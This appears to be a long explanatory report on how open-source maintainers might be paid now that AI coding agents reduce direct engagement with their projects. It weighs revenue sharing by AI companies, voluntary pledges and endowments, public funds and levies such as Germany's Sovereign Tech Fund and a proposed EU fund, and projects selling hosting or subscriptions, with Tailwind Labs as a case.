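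The companies would have to agree on the percentage, the revenue it applies to and how to count packages. Without a shared definition of coding revenue, a company could lower its bill by classifying some of that revenue as something else. The companies would also need to trust someone with their usage data, from which competitors could learn how many projects their agents build and for what purposes. An independent body could collect the data, publish only the totals for each package and pay the maintainers. Competition authorities might examine any deal in which rivals agree on a common charge, especially if the companies pass it on to customers.

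Even an agreement among all the large AI companies would miss some users. Koren said on Practical AI that a computer not much bigger than a laptop can already run openly available models about as good as the best ones of the previous summer. Someone who runs a coding agent this way pays no subscription, so there is no revenue to share. If many programmers did this, engagement with projects would keep falling while the shared revenue shrank.

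Whitacre tried to arrange something similar a couple of years before the paper. He proposed that large cloud providers add a line for open source to their customers' invoices, and he discussed the idea with a couple of companies. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" concludes that the infrastructure for its remedies largely exists and that "what is needed is coordination and will". Whitacre agrees, but his conversations made it "crystal clear" to him that both are hard to get. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that payments can reach a level people accept as sufficient unless they are compulsory.

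Seldo reaches a similar conclusion from the history of open source. He argues that software that is free for any use is a stable outcome, because a project that requires a little in return tends to lose to one that requires nothing. He therefore wants package registries to collect money from companies and pass some of it on to maintainers. Since all the AI companies download from the same registries, they would not need to agree among themselves, but the registries would have to be willing to charge.

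AI companies have been more willing to donate than to share revenue. The Register's *Open source isn't a tip jar* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have donated to open-source projects, and Briefly's summary of the article gives the total as $12.5 million. That is about five times the yearly pool in the $20 example, which shows that rivals can support the same cause with substantial sums. But donors choose the amount and can stop at any time, whereas revenue sharing would commit the companies to payments that grow with their sales.

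As of December 2026, no AI company or app-building service is known to have shared subscription revenue with maintainers by package usage, even as a pilot. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered maintainers six months of free subscriptions (The Decoder, *OpenAI offers open source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro*; Willison, 2026, *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*), but neither offer pays maintainers for agents' use of their packages.

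The closest example is CodeRabbit, which sells AI code reviews. According to its post *We are committed to supporting open source*, CodeRabbit gave maintainers more than $600,000 in 2025. About $267,000 of that went to 74 developers through GitHub Sponsors and a similar service, Open Collective, an average of about $3,600 each. CodeRabbit sponsored 18% of the maintainers of the packages its product directly depends on. This links payment to particular packages, but the company decides how much to give, and the packages are those in its own software. Under the economists' scheme, an AI company would also pay for the packages its agents install for millions of customers.

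## Companies, AI developers and endowments give voluntarily

CodeRabbit's payments are gifts, and some people in open source think gifts are the right way to fund it. Whitacre thinks the economists are wrong to treat open source as a business model. He calls it a "community-based development model" and distinguishes a project from any company that sells something alongside it. In his view, Tailwind Labs subsidizes Tailwind CSS with its income from templates. If the templates stop selling, he argues, the project loses a subsidy and people get hurt, but open source survives as a way of developing software. He wants funding that suits "a gift community and not a market economy".

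Members of a gift community give code, time or money, and the others think well of them for it. Unlike customers in a market, they have no claim to anything specific in return. Whitacre wants companies to give on the same terms, with public credit as their reward.

Artem Zakharchenko, the only full-time maintainer of the testing tool Mock Service Worker, told Spotify that he had tried to pay his most active contributors but that almost nobody would accept money. He needed money himself, and had spent most of an earlier gift from Spotify on putting "some food on the table" while he worked on the project. Full-time maintainers need an income, even if occasional contributors may be happy to work for nothing.

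Large enough gifts could replace the income that maintainers lose to AI. In the paper's main example, a maintainer who used to earn $100,000 a year would need about $58,700 from sources other than direct users.

### The Open Source Pledge

Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, launched the Open Source Pledge in 2024 with more than 20 other organizations. Members promise to pay at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, so a company with 50 developers owes at least $100,000 a year. According to the PHP Foundation (2024), members must also publish a yearly report of their payments and give the money directly to maintainers. Each company decides whom to pay and how, as Open Source Collective's *Why the Open Source Pledge is both relevant and timely* explains.

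The $2,000 comes from a benchmark that Sentry adopted for itself in 2021. Sentry's own gifts grew from about $260,000 in 2022 to $750,000 in 2025 and $1 million in 2026, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Sentry and Miricioiu, 2026).

Members of the Pledge had paid $4.5 million by January 2026, according to Whitacre's *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* (2026). In October, the Pledge's director, Vlad Miricioiu, put the total at $7.2 million in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026). That is an increase of $2.7 million in a little under ten months, or about $3.3 million a year. If every member paid only the minimum, this annual amount would cover about 1,650 of their developers. It would support about 56 maintainers at $58,700 each.

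Companies can divide their donations among many recipients or concentrate them on a few. In 2022, Sentry divided $241,380 among 191 recipients, an average of about $1,260 each. Spotify's yearly fund gave €70,000 from its 2025 budget to three projects, including €30,000 for the video software FFmpeg. Small gifts reward more people, but none is large enough for a maintainer to give up another job.

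Many companies don't know whom to pay. Miricioiu told RedMonk that members kept asking which maintainers they depended on, so he began to scan their dependencies for them. The resulting lists missed many dependencies. For example, a program may contain another program in compiled form without naming it. It was also hard to tell which projects still had an active maintainer. He and several colleagues have since founded the Software Stewardship Lab, which studies such problems.

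### The Open Source Endowment

The Open Source Endowment, a US charity that launched publicly in February 2026, is meant to provide money even when donors stop giving. It invests every public donation and spends only part of the returns, as many universities do. According to Open Source Endowment's *FAQ*, it aims to spend 5% of the fund each year, so

capital = yearly payout / 0.05

Every dollar of yearly payout therefore needs $20 of capital. The table applies this rule to several payouts.

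| Yearly payout | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| $38,850 | $777,000 (the present fund) |
| $58,700 (one maintainer in the paper's example) | $1.17 million |
| $3.3 million (the Pledge's recent yearly rate) | $66 million |
| $5 million | $100 million (the Endowment's target) |
| $587 million (for every $1 billion once earned from direct users) | $11.7 billion |

Open Source Endowment's *Our Mission* puts the fund at $777,000, which is too little to support even one such maintainer. The fund launched with commitments of more than $750,000 from over 60 founding donors. It now has 117 donors, but its capital has hardly grown. The founders hope to reach $100 million within seven years, which would be nearly 130 times the fund's current size.

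The payments will keep their value only if the investments do well. The Endowment expects to earn 6% to 8% a year, which leaves 1% to 3%, minus running costs, to reinvest after the 5% payout. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a fund that earns 6% will lose about a quarter of its purchasing power over 20 years, while one that earns 8% will gain about a tenth.

The Endowment chooses projects by scoring them on value and risk. The value score depends on downloads, the number of other packages that need the project, and published ratings of how critical it is. The risk score rises if one or two people do most of the work, the code is complex, the security record is poor, or each active contributor has a heavy workload. The scoring also follows dependencies from popular languages such as Python down to older libraries written in C, which few Python programmers see.

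A project must also have an open-source licence, be active, show some sign of wanting funding and not be closely tied to a company. The last rule would probably exclude Tailwind CSS. People then check the candidates, partly to see whether they already have enough money, and the board approves grants of up to $5,000.

The first grants, in August 2026, gave four projects $2,500 each. That was about a quarter of what the 5% rule allows in a year. The programmer bmitch (2026) objected at the launch that short-term grants leave maintainers without a lasting income, so they still need a day job. The fund is permanent, but it doesn't guarantee any maintainer a second grant. Donors can make larger grants when they pool money to spend rather than invest. The Software Sustainability Institute describes a fund for life-science software that offers up to $1 million for a widely used library.

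A large gift of shares could change the Endowment's finances. It accepts shares in private companies and can hold them until the company is sold or goes public. AI companies have valuable shares to give, but they may prefer to run their own charities. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if stockholders agree. Investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake could be worth almost $50 billion and, at a 5% payout, provide about $2.5 billion a year. Anthropic has said little about who will receive the money and has not promised any to open source.

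### Cash and free AI access from AI companies

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Two programmes within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Alpha-Omega has paid for security audits and placed security experts with open-source projects.

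AI models now find so many possible security flaws that maintainers struggle to check the reports, and AWS describes the donors' gift as help with this surge. The money pays for additional work and does not replace income that maintainers lost because users stopped visiting their projects. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem and that overworked maintainers needed help sorting the reports.

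Anthropic also gave cash. In January, it promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. The foundation said the money would go mainly to security but would also support its core work on the language (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). In April, Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects, for infrastructure, security and community (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). The Apache gift later became the first contribution to a $10 million programme on responsible AI, so it should not be counted twice.

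Anthropic's April donation of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF may also have been counted already, as its share of the $12.5 million gift in March. The Linux Foundation reported the donation in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, about Anthropic's programme for using AI to find security flaws. AWS said that its own share of the March gift was $2.5 million. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts five donors, treating Microsoft and GitHub as one, so equal shares would be exactly $2.5 million each. The large cash gifts total $15.5 million if Anthropic's April donation was part of the March gift, or $18 million if it was new money.

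OpenAI has also sponsored open-source projects with more than $160,000. Its better-known $1 million *Codex open source fund* offers projects credits for using its models rather than cash. Each project can get up to $25,000 in credits, so the fund could give the maximum to only 40 projects.

| Gift | Amount | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash** | | |
| Several companies to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Security |
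| Anthropic to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5 million, possibly included above | Security |
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Mainly security, some core work |
| Anthropic to the Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Infrastructure, security and community |
| OpenAI's sponsorships | Over $160,000 | Support for projects |
| **Free AI access** | | |
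| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Security, including at large companies |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Security |
| OpenAI's Codex Open Source Fund | $1 million | Coding, code review and releases |

At least $12.5 million of the cash is for security. The two foundations can spend up to $3 million on other things, but that money pays for shared services and staff, and the maintainer of a small package may receive none of it.

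The free access looks far more generous than the cash, but their dollar values are hard to compare. Companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase take part in Project Glasswing, so open-source projects will receive only some of its $100 million in credits. The $35 million fund, which Anthropic announced in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is for organizations that help maintainers secure their software. Maintainers also cannot use credits for living expenses, and an AI company with spare computing power can provide them for less than their list price.

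Anthropic and OpenAI offered individual maintainers six-month subscriptions, each worth $1,200 at the list price of $200 a month. Willison found in the small print that Anthropic would accept up to 10,000 people, so its offer was worth at most $12 million at list price. The subscriptions may save maintainers time, but they do not provide an income.

Anthropic has since made the offer easier for maintainers of obscure packages to get. It first required 5,000 GitHub stars or a million npm downloads a month, though other maintainers could apply with an explanation. Under Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship*, maintainers now also qualify if 100 other packages depend on theirs, regardless of its stars. OpenAI publishes no such thresholds.

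### Company contributions in the 2024 survey

All these sums are tiny beside the estimated $7.7 billion a year that organizations contribute to open source (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, 2024). Researchers from Harvard, GitHub and the Linux Foundation surveyed organizations, and 159 of the 501 that responded supplied usable figures, which added up to $1.7 billion a year. The researchers then estimated the total for about 21,400 organizations whose employees contribute code on GitHub.

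The total ranges from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion under other reasonable assumptions about wages and the number of contributing organizations. The respondents were probably more generous than most, and the researchers had to correct for that. One organization reported employee time worth $622 million, more than a third of the $1.7 billion. The survey predates coding agents, so it cannot show whether AI has changed what companies contribute.

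Employees' working time made up 86% of the reported contributions. This work keeps many projects alive, but the employer usually chooses which ones, and it doesn't help an outside maintainer who has lost customers. Cash made up the other 14%, which would be about $1.1 billion of the $7.7 billion. The large cash gifts from AI companies in 2026 come to roughly 1.5% of that.

Even the cash rarely reaches maintainers. Carter and Woodward (2024) report in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* that, of $162 million in cash from respondents, 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations and projects, and 4%, or about $6.5 million, to individual maintainers. If other organizations divided their money the same way, maintainers would receive about $43 million a year worldwide, enough to pay about 730 people $58,700 each.

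The survey leaves out most gifts from individuals, many of which go through GitHub Sponsors. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that total payments through the service have passed $100 million and that the latest $10 million took five months, or about $24 million a year. More than 70,000 maintainers and organizations take part, so the average is about $340 a year each.

### Free riding and public credit

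The temptation to let others pay is even stronger here than among a few AI companies, because far more companies share the benefit of each gift. Suppose a company with 100 developers pays $200,000 under the Pledge, and the work it funds is worth $2 million, spread evenly over 1,000 companies. The company gets back only $2,000, so it loses $198,000 unless the public credit is worth that much to it, perhaps because it attracts good programmers.

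This is why Whitacre's argument depends on social pressure. Membership sets a company apart while few companies give. If nearly all gave, members would get little praise, but a company that refused could lose respect. Giving could then become an ordinary expense that few companies question. The Pledge is still far from that point, with payments that would cover fewer than 2,000 developers.

Credit also influences which projects receive money, because a sponsor gains more attention by supporting a familiar project. FFmpeg's Kieran Kunhya told Spotify that well-known donors raise awareness of the project and benefit by showing that they care. Koren expects popular libraries to keep finding sponsors while niche ones suffer.

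Maintainers of little-known packages already had trouble getting donations before AI. The programmer Feross, who experimented with ways of funding his own work, wrote that people who maintain packages "no one installs directly" have the hardest time. Ronacher, another open-source programmer, gave an example in 2022 of how such maintainers are overlooked. He and the creators of lxml, a Python package, received badges on their GitHub profiles because their code had flown to Mars. Daniel Veillard, who maintained the library lxml is built on, did not get one because the badges were based on the list of Python dependencies.

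The Endowment scores projects to find important ones that lack money, which could correct some of this bias. But donors who want credit for helping a famous project may prefer to pay that project directly. The Endowment also gives corporate donors no say in how it is run, which protects its independence but may make it less attractive to them.

### Large donors and bad years

A few donors supply much of the money. If the Pledge's October total includes Sentry's latest gift, Sentry provided more than a third of what members paid between January and October. Anthropic appears to have given about a third of the cash donated by the AI companies. Either company could stop giving without breaking a contract.

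Most donors are technology companies, so a downturn could also lead several of them to cut their gifts at the same time. The Open Source Endowment warns that a weak market or a new corporate strategy can suddenly end support for a project. Kunhya asked companies either to provide "repeatable funding" that could pay full-time developers or to have their own developers work on FFmpeg.

An endowment protects future funding but pays out slowly. If a company gives $1,000 directly to a maintainer, the full amount is available immediately. The same gift to the Endowment provides about $50 a year, so it takes 20 years to provide $1,000. If AI is already driving maintainers away, many may have quit by then.

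For a project that only needs to survive a few bad years, an ordinary reserve would be much cheaper than an endowment. If a project receives $100,000 a year and donors halve their gifts for two years, $100,000 in savings would cover the shortfall. An endowment that paid out $100,000 every year would need $2 million. The reserve would run out if donations never recovered, so it suits projects with loyal sponsors better than projects that have never had any.

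## Contributions collected through taxes, levies or invoices

Endowments and reserves help only if someone donates to them. A company can use open source for years without paying, and supporters of compulsory contributions expect most companies to do so, even when every company would gain if all of them paid.

### Why companies leave the bill to others

Economists call open-source software a public good because one company's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and the licence lets everyone use the code whether or not they pay.

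Suppose ten companies depend on the same package. Each can pay $10,000 a year towards its upkeep, and every $10,000 of upkeep is worth $3,000 to each company, or $30,000 in total. The table shows one company's gain after subtracting its own payment.

| Other companies that pay | Gain if the company pays | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $20,000 | $27,000 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $15,000 |
| 0 | −$7,000 | $0 |

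Whatever the others do, the company is $7,000 better off if it keeps its money. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains. A law that made all ten pay would leave each $20,000 better off, so a company could sensibly support the law and still refuse to pay without it.

In *Open Source Is a Restaurant*, a post on his blog Open Path, Whitacre compares paying for open source to splitting the bill for a group meal. The companies have already eaten, but someone "forgot" their wallet, so the rest must cover that share. He doubts that charity can raise enough money, because he estimates that all US corporate giving comes to about $25 billion a year, or 0.1% of a $25 trillion economy. He thinks social pressure might, if companies came to pay their share to avoid looking like "deadbeats" to their peers.

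Mitchell Hashimoto is less hopeful. Whitacre quotes him as saying that people may never accept the payments as sufficient unless the money is "forced, taxed". People can always ask a donor for more, whereas a tax sets an amount for everyone.

### Too few projects even without AI

Koren and colleagues find a similar problem on the developers' side. Their first theorem compares the number of projects that developers start with the number that would be best for society, which is the m that maximizes

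U(m) − m · Φ(m)

Here U is the benefit to users and Φ (phi) is the cost of building one project. Koren and colleagues show that developers start too few projects whenever their reward per user is lower than the value a user gets from the software. They estimate that value at roughly a thousand times what developers spend, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

The theorem applies to a world without AI, so replacing all the income that AI takes away would only restore the shortage that existed before AI. The theorem supports paying maintainers more than they earned from engagement, but a government cannot use it to work out how much more. Taken literally, the paper's formulas and its thousandfold estimate imply that society should start about 43,000 times as many projects as developers do now.

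The theorem also does not favour taxes over other sources of money. Koren and colleagues suggest either raising developers' rewards, as GitHub Sponsors does, or lowering their costs through grants. The argument for compulsory contributions is that the ten companies would not raise enough by themselves.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund

Whitacre's best example of tax funding is the Sovereign Tech Fund, which the German government has financed since 2022 to invest in software that many other programs are built on. In late 2024 it became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency. By then it had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies, an average of just under €400,000 each, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. By comparison, the Open Source Endowment's first grants were $2,500 each.

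heise's *More than funding* reported about 500 applications totaling €114 million, nearly five times what the fund had made available. The government planned to raise the funding to €29 million in its next budget.

Maintainers apply through an online platform and must check their project against the published criteria themselves, since the agency gives no advice before they apply. Whitacre likens such grants to consulting, because maintainers propose a defined piece of work and the government checks that they did it. The money pays for maintenance and security. The agency also runs a fellowship for individual maintainers, a programme for finding and fixing bugs, and a series of technical challenges.

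The German figures cover only the fund's spending. There is more evidence on how projects fared after funding from the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, which has given about €190 million to more than 1,700 projects since 2018, or roughly €110,000 each. Many of them build new tools, whereas the German fund concentrates on existing ones. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy Gartner in which 74% of projects continued after their first grant and 32% obtained renewed or additional funding. Without a comparison with rejected applicants, it is unclear how many projects would have survived anyway. The current projects will end by 2027, but in June the Dutch foundation NLnet was still awarding grants, to 67 new projects (NLnet's *67 Open Technology Projects awarded NGI grants* (2026)).

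### What paying for upkeep would achieve in the model

In the "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" model, releasing and maintaining a package has a fixed cost τ (tau), and the number of released packages is proportional to π/τ, where π is the reward per user. Payments per user raise π, while upkeep grants reduce the part of τ that maintainers have to cover. If AI cuts π by 70%, a government can keep the number of packages unchanged by paying 70% of τ for every package.

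The paper does not work out this case, but its formulas imply that at 70% adoption, developers would still start 70% fewer projects, because the grants do not help with the cost of building them. Average quality would fall by a third, since fewer projects would compete to be released. AI's productivity gain would exactly offset that fall, so users would be as well off as before.

The grants would cost about $35 for every $100 that maintainers used to earn. Payments per user could keep users equally well off for about $25, but the number of packages would drop by 45%. Public maintenance funding therefore suits a government that wants to preserve existing packages, but does little to encourage new ones. The calculation assumes that every released package gets a grant, whereas Germany's fund is highly selective.

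### Where the European fund stands

OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, led a study of how the EU could copy the German fund on a larger scale. GitHub, which helped pay for the study, summarizes the plan in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. The fund would identify the EU's most critical dependencies, pay for their maintenance, security and improvement, and strengthen the wider open-source community. A new EU institution would run it (the "moonshot" model), or a group of member states would start it with their own money and apply for more from the EU (the "pragmatic" model).

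The proposed budget is at least €350 million over seven years, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). If one euro equalled one dollar and maintainers received the full €50 million a year, it would pay about 850 of them the $58,700 that each needs from AI-mediated users in the paper's main example.

In May 2026, maintainers, companies and civil-society groups asked the European Commission for such a fund in OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026). On 3 June, the Commission responded to similar requests with *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), in which it admits that the €800 million it has allocated to open source under the current long-term budget lacks a focus on long-term upkeep. It plans to create an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" for essential components and to list the dependencies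 that leave Europe most exposed. It will measure success partly by the share of listed dependencies that receive support.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had asked for a European fund and thinks the strategy addresses its requests. The Free Software Foundation Europe was more cautious, writing in *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) that the strategy would succeed only with binding rules and long-term funding.

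By late 2026 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency was running a pilot of a European fund with French, Dutch and German public bodies and a consortium of member states. The money comes from the EU and the agency's own budget. This arrangement is close to the pragmatic model. Until 30 November, the agency used its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* to ask developers anywhere in the world to name important projects and describe their problems. The answers will shape the pilot's priorities, but naming a project did not count as an application.

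A larger fund depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. OpenForum Europe wants the EU to make the fund a priority in that budget and member states to pool money for it. EU leaders were still negotiating the budget in late November, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The similarly named €50 billion fund in that title is a separate one that would buy stakes in technology companies to keep them in Europe (Kitson, 2026, *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*). It would be more than 140 times the size of the proposed open-source fund.

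### A line on the cloud bill

Companies could also pay through bills they already receive. Whitacre proposed that cloud providers add a charge for open source to their invoices. His colleague Ronacher (2024), in *Accidental Spending*, explains why this might raise more than appeals for donations. A team that rents servers soon adds logging, firewalls and other extras, and the company pays for them with little discussion because they come on the same bill. By contrast, someone has to propose a donation to open source, defend it and get it approved. If the contribution were a line on the invoice, the company would pay it as it pays for the other extras.

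At Ronacher's example rate of 3%, a company with a cloud bill of $50,000 a month would pay $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. The same rate would raise about $1 billion from $33 billion of bills. Whitacre estimated in 2024 that less than $1 billion would be enough to solve open source's funding crisis.

The charge would resemble a tax because it would rise automatically with spending and reach companies that had never thought of giving. But no law would require a provider to add it, and a customer could refuse it or move to another provider. Whitacre has called the idea a "voluntary tax". How closely it resembles a real tax depends on the default. Ronacher compares a fixed charge to the VAT on a restaurant bill, and an optional one to the tips suggested on a receipt. If the charge were optional, each customer could save 3% by declining it, which would bring back the problem of the ten companies.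 A fixed charge would move that problem to the providers, because any provider that left it out would be cheaper.

Ronacher doubts that the money would reach the right projects. Sentry's tool for replaying what a user did on a website depends on a package called rrweb, but Sentry keeps its own copy of the code, so rrweb does not appear in its list of dependencies. A formula based on such lists or on downloads would undervalue rrweb. He concludes that an invoice line would make money easier to collect but much harder to distribute well. For now, he prefers deliberate giving.

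### A levy on AI companies

A legal levy would be unavoidable, because every provider would have to charge it. The closest proposal is OSnews' *The EU needs a corporate open source contribution tax*. The tax would apply to every technology corporation operating in the European Economic Area, whether or not it uses open source, and could depend on revenue, number of users or both. A common fund would pay maintainers who live in the area. The proposal compares the tax to insurance, which people pay for even if they never make a claim.

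No government appears to have proposed a levy on AI companies for open source by December 2026. A 1% levy on a €20 monthly subscription would raise €2.40 a year, so about 21 million subscribers would cover the €50 million a year proposed for the European fund. Unlike voluntary revenue sharing, a levy would not require AI companies to agree among themselves, and the money could go out as grants without counting how often agents use each package.

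European countries have long collected money for musicians and authors in a similar way. West Germany introduced a charge on tape recorders in 1965 because nobody could track what people copied at home, and many European countries now add a charge to blank discs, memory cards or phones. Buyers pay it whether or not they copy anything. Collecting societies divide the money among rights holders, using estimates of what people copy.

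These levies show that a government can charge for a use it cannot observe, and can collect from foreign manufacturers when they sell in its market. A charge on hardware would apply to people who run AI models on their own computers and pay no subscription, but also to people who never write software. The legal justification for copying levies is that they compensate rights holders for copies they could otherwise forbid. This does not apply to open-source maintainers, who have already permitted the use, so a levy for them would have to be justified by the public-good argument.

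The basis for a charge also affects how companies behave. Ronacher recalls the old window tax, which officials could enforce by counting windows from the street, but which led owners to brick them up. He likes the number of developers as a basis for the Open Source Pledge because outsiders can roughly check it, and he notes that $2,000 per developer is less than a fifth of the payroll tax for social insurance on a typical US developer. But a compulsory charge per developer would reward companies for replacing developers with coding agents, which may install just as many packages. A levy on AI subscriptions would grow with the agents' use.

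### Who chooses, who benefits and who pays

One reader of the OSnews proposal asked who would decide which projects deserve money. Governments have an advantage over private donors in deciding this, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list the software components in their products and lets authorities demand the lists. The Commission wants to use the lists to find the most exposed dependencies, which could reveal packages that download counts miss.

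A public fund that chooses packages from a list built for security will favour infrastructure, whose maintainers rarely earned much from engagement and so have little of that income to lose. Tailwind CSS lost a great deal of it, but the failure of a styling framework would be unlikely to threaten hospitals or banks. A public fund may therefore do more to relieve the funding shortage that existed before AI than to help the projects AI has hurt.

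Another reader warned that revenue from an open-source tax would be absorbed into general spending on pensions or defence. An ordinary tax does carry that risk, but copying levies usually avoid it because the money goes to collecting societies rather than the state budget.

Countries, like companies, are tempted to let others pay, since software that Germany funds is free to use everywhere else. But not every country has to join for a fund to work. If the ten companies in the earlier example were countries and only four contributed, each of the four would pay $10,000 and receive $12,000 in benefits, while the other six would receive the same benefits without paying. A group as large as the EU could therefore benefit from a fund even if the United States and China contributed nothing.

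A government may still prefer to support its own citizens, as the OSnews proposal would. That makes the tax easier to defend to voters but leaves out foreign maintainers whose packages the country needs. The planned European fund would invest in important software worldwide, according to OpenForum Europe's *The Economic, Legal, and Political Feasibility of an EU Sovereign Tech Fund*. The Commission also wants Europe to be able to "fork" essential projects (copy the code and develop it separately). Money spent on forking would protect European users without paying the original maintainers.

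Public grants can also be slow. After Germany's parliament failed to approve a 2025 budget before that year's election, the Sovereign Tech Agency warned applicants in *Applications Open* that decisions might take several months longer. In January 2026, Tailwind Labs expected that it could not pay its staff in about six months if nothing changed. Whitacre objects even to grants that arrive on time, because he wants anyone who writes widely used software to receive fair pay without jumping through hoops, and "grants are hoops". A levy distributed according to usage would spare maintainers the application, though it would reward popularity over need.

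Companies would probably pass at least part of a levy on to their customers, as one OSnews reader pointed out. This matters less if the customers also benefit from the software, but the cost is harder to justify for people who use AI only to write letters. A levy could also lead companies to cut what they already give, most of which is employees' working time. Another reader suggested tax deductions for companies that publish, maintain or fund open source. If companies could subtract such contributions from the levy, those that already contribute their share would pay little more, and most of the new money would come from those that contribute nothing.

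## Projects charge for something themselves

A project that earns its own money doesn't need a donor or a new law. This is the third policy direction that Koren and colleagues propose. They suggest that projects sell licences to large companies, services to developers, or access through an API, with customers paying for the requests their programs send.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" warns that such income "reduces the rate of decline but cannot prevent collapse" if AI-mediated users pay nothing. The paper's formulas support the claim that it slows the decline. Suppose 70% of users have moved to AI, and 30% of maintainers' old income does not depend on how users reach the software. Income per user then falls by 49%, instead of the 70% it would fall if all of it depended on direct users. Developers start about half as many projects as before AI, instead of about a quarter, and users' welfare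 falls by about 5% instead of 36%.

The second half goes beyond the formulas. Income that doesn't depend on engagement remains even when every user goes through AI, so in this example income per user never drops below 30% of its old level. It can collapse only if the sales themselves depend on engagement, as Tailwind's template sales did. A product reliably protects income only if customers would still find and want it without visiting the project.

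*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* does not propose making users pay for open-source code, although Masiero's article for heise, *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, reported that the study called for open-source software to be available only for a fee. Charging for copies would raise little money, because an open-source licence allows the first buyer to give the code to everyone else. A project therefore has to sell something other than the code, or stop publishing the code as open source.

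### Tailwind after the layoffs

Tailwind Labs tried both sponsorship and a new product. On 8 January 2026, two days after the layoffs, Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable and two other companies promised to sponsor the company, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. In March, Wathan said on Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship alone covered the company's expenses. He gave no amounts, and the layoffs had reduced expenses, so income may not have returned to its old level.

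Sponsors get publicity on Tailwind's website and direct contact with its team, which deals with their bug reports sooner. Wathan compared sponsorship to an insurance policy for companies that rely on the framework. But he told Tighten that he was wary of depending on sponsorship, because a company in trouble would cut it first. Many sponsors had joined while the layoffs were in the news and supporting Tailwind was good publicity, and he did not know how long they would stay.

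Wathan also reconsidered Tailwind Labs' one-time charge of about $400 for its templates. Rob Walling, who hosts Startups for the Rest of Us, thought yearly subscriptions would have slowed the decline. Suppose a company that has been gaining 100 new customers a year starts gaining only 50. If customers pay once, revenue halves immediately. If they pay yearly and 70% renew each year, revenue falls by only 15% in the first year, although it eventually halves too.

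Wathan doubted that subscriptions would have saved the business. Customers could have downloaded every template and cancelled, and those who now ask an AI for designs would have cancelled anyway. But he thought Tailwind Labs should have sold team subscriptions from the start, because companies mind recurring charges less than individuals do and need access for new staff.

Wathan's new product, ui.sh, was meant to help customers' AI tools produce better designs and interface code. He planned to sell it by subscription, which would have let Tailwind Labs earn money from people who build with AI.

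It was tried only briefly. On 9 September, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the e-commerce company was taking over the business and that ui.sh and the templates would accept no new customers. Existing customers keep their access. The same team will maintain Tailwind CSS under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The companies did not disclose the price, according to *Tailwind finds "stable, long-term home" with Shopify acquisition* (2026).

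Shopify, whose own products depend on Tailwind, now employs the framework's maintainers, so their pay no longer depends on visits to the documentation. This is good for the project but does not show that it could have supported itself through sales. It also leaves Tailwind dependent on one company's priorities. If Shopify stopped funding the work, other people could continue the code, but nobody would have to pay the team.

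AI companies have bought open-source businesses too. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) cites Anthropic's purchase of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and OpenAI's announced deal for Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Bun had no revenue. Either buyer could have copied the code for free, so Bleasel concludes that they "paid for the people". Few maintainers can count on such an offer, because the buyer has to want both the project and the people who know it best.

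### Hosting, support and company licences

According to Bleasel, users value open source for more than the code. They can inspect and repair the software themselves, and they benefit from its community and its maintainers' knowledge. They may also pay the maintainers to host it, which means running it on the maintainers' servers and handling upgrades. Hosting is the easiest of these to sell, because customers pay to avoid work that continues for as long as they use the software.

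Coding agents make it easier for customers to host software themselves, but they can also bring in business. Bleasel reports that AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source database hosting company. A new database may not bring in a paying customer, but when it does, the project charges the AI-mediated user directly and doesn't need an AI company to share revenue or count packages.

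A free project can also attract potential customers for a separate paid product. Vercel gives away Next.js, a framework for building websites, and sells a closed-source service for hosting those sites. But rivals can also sell Next.js hosting without paying for the framework's development. Cloudflare has built its own version of the framework, vinext, which it recommends to customers who want to run Next.js sites on its servers.

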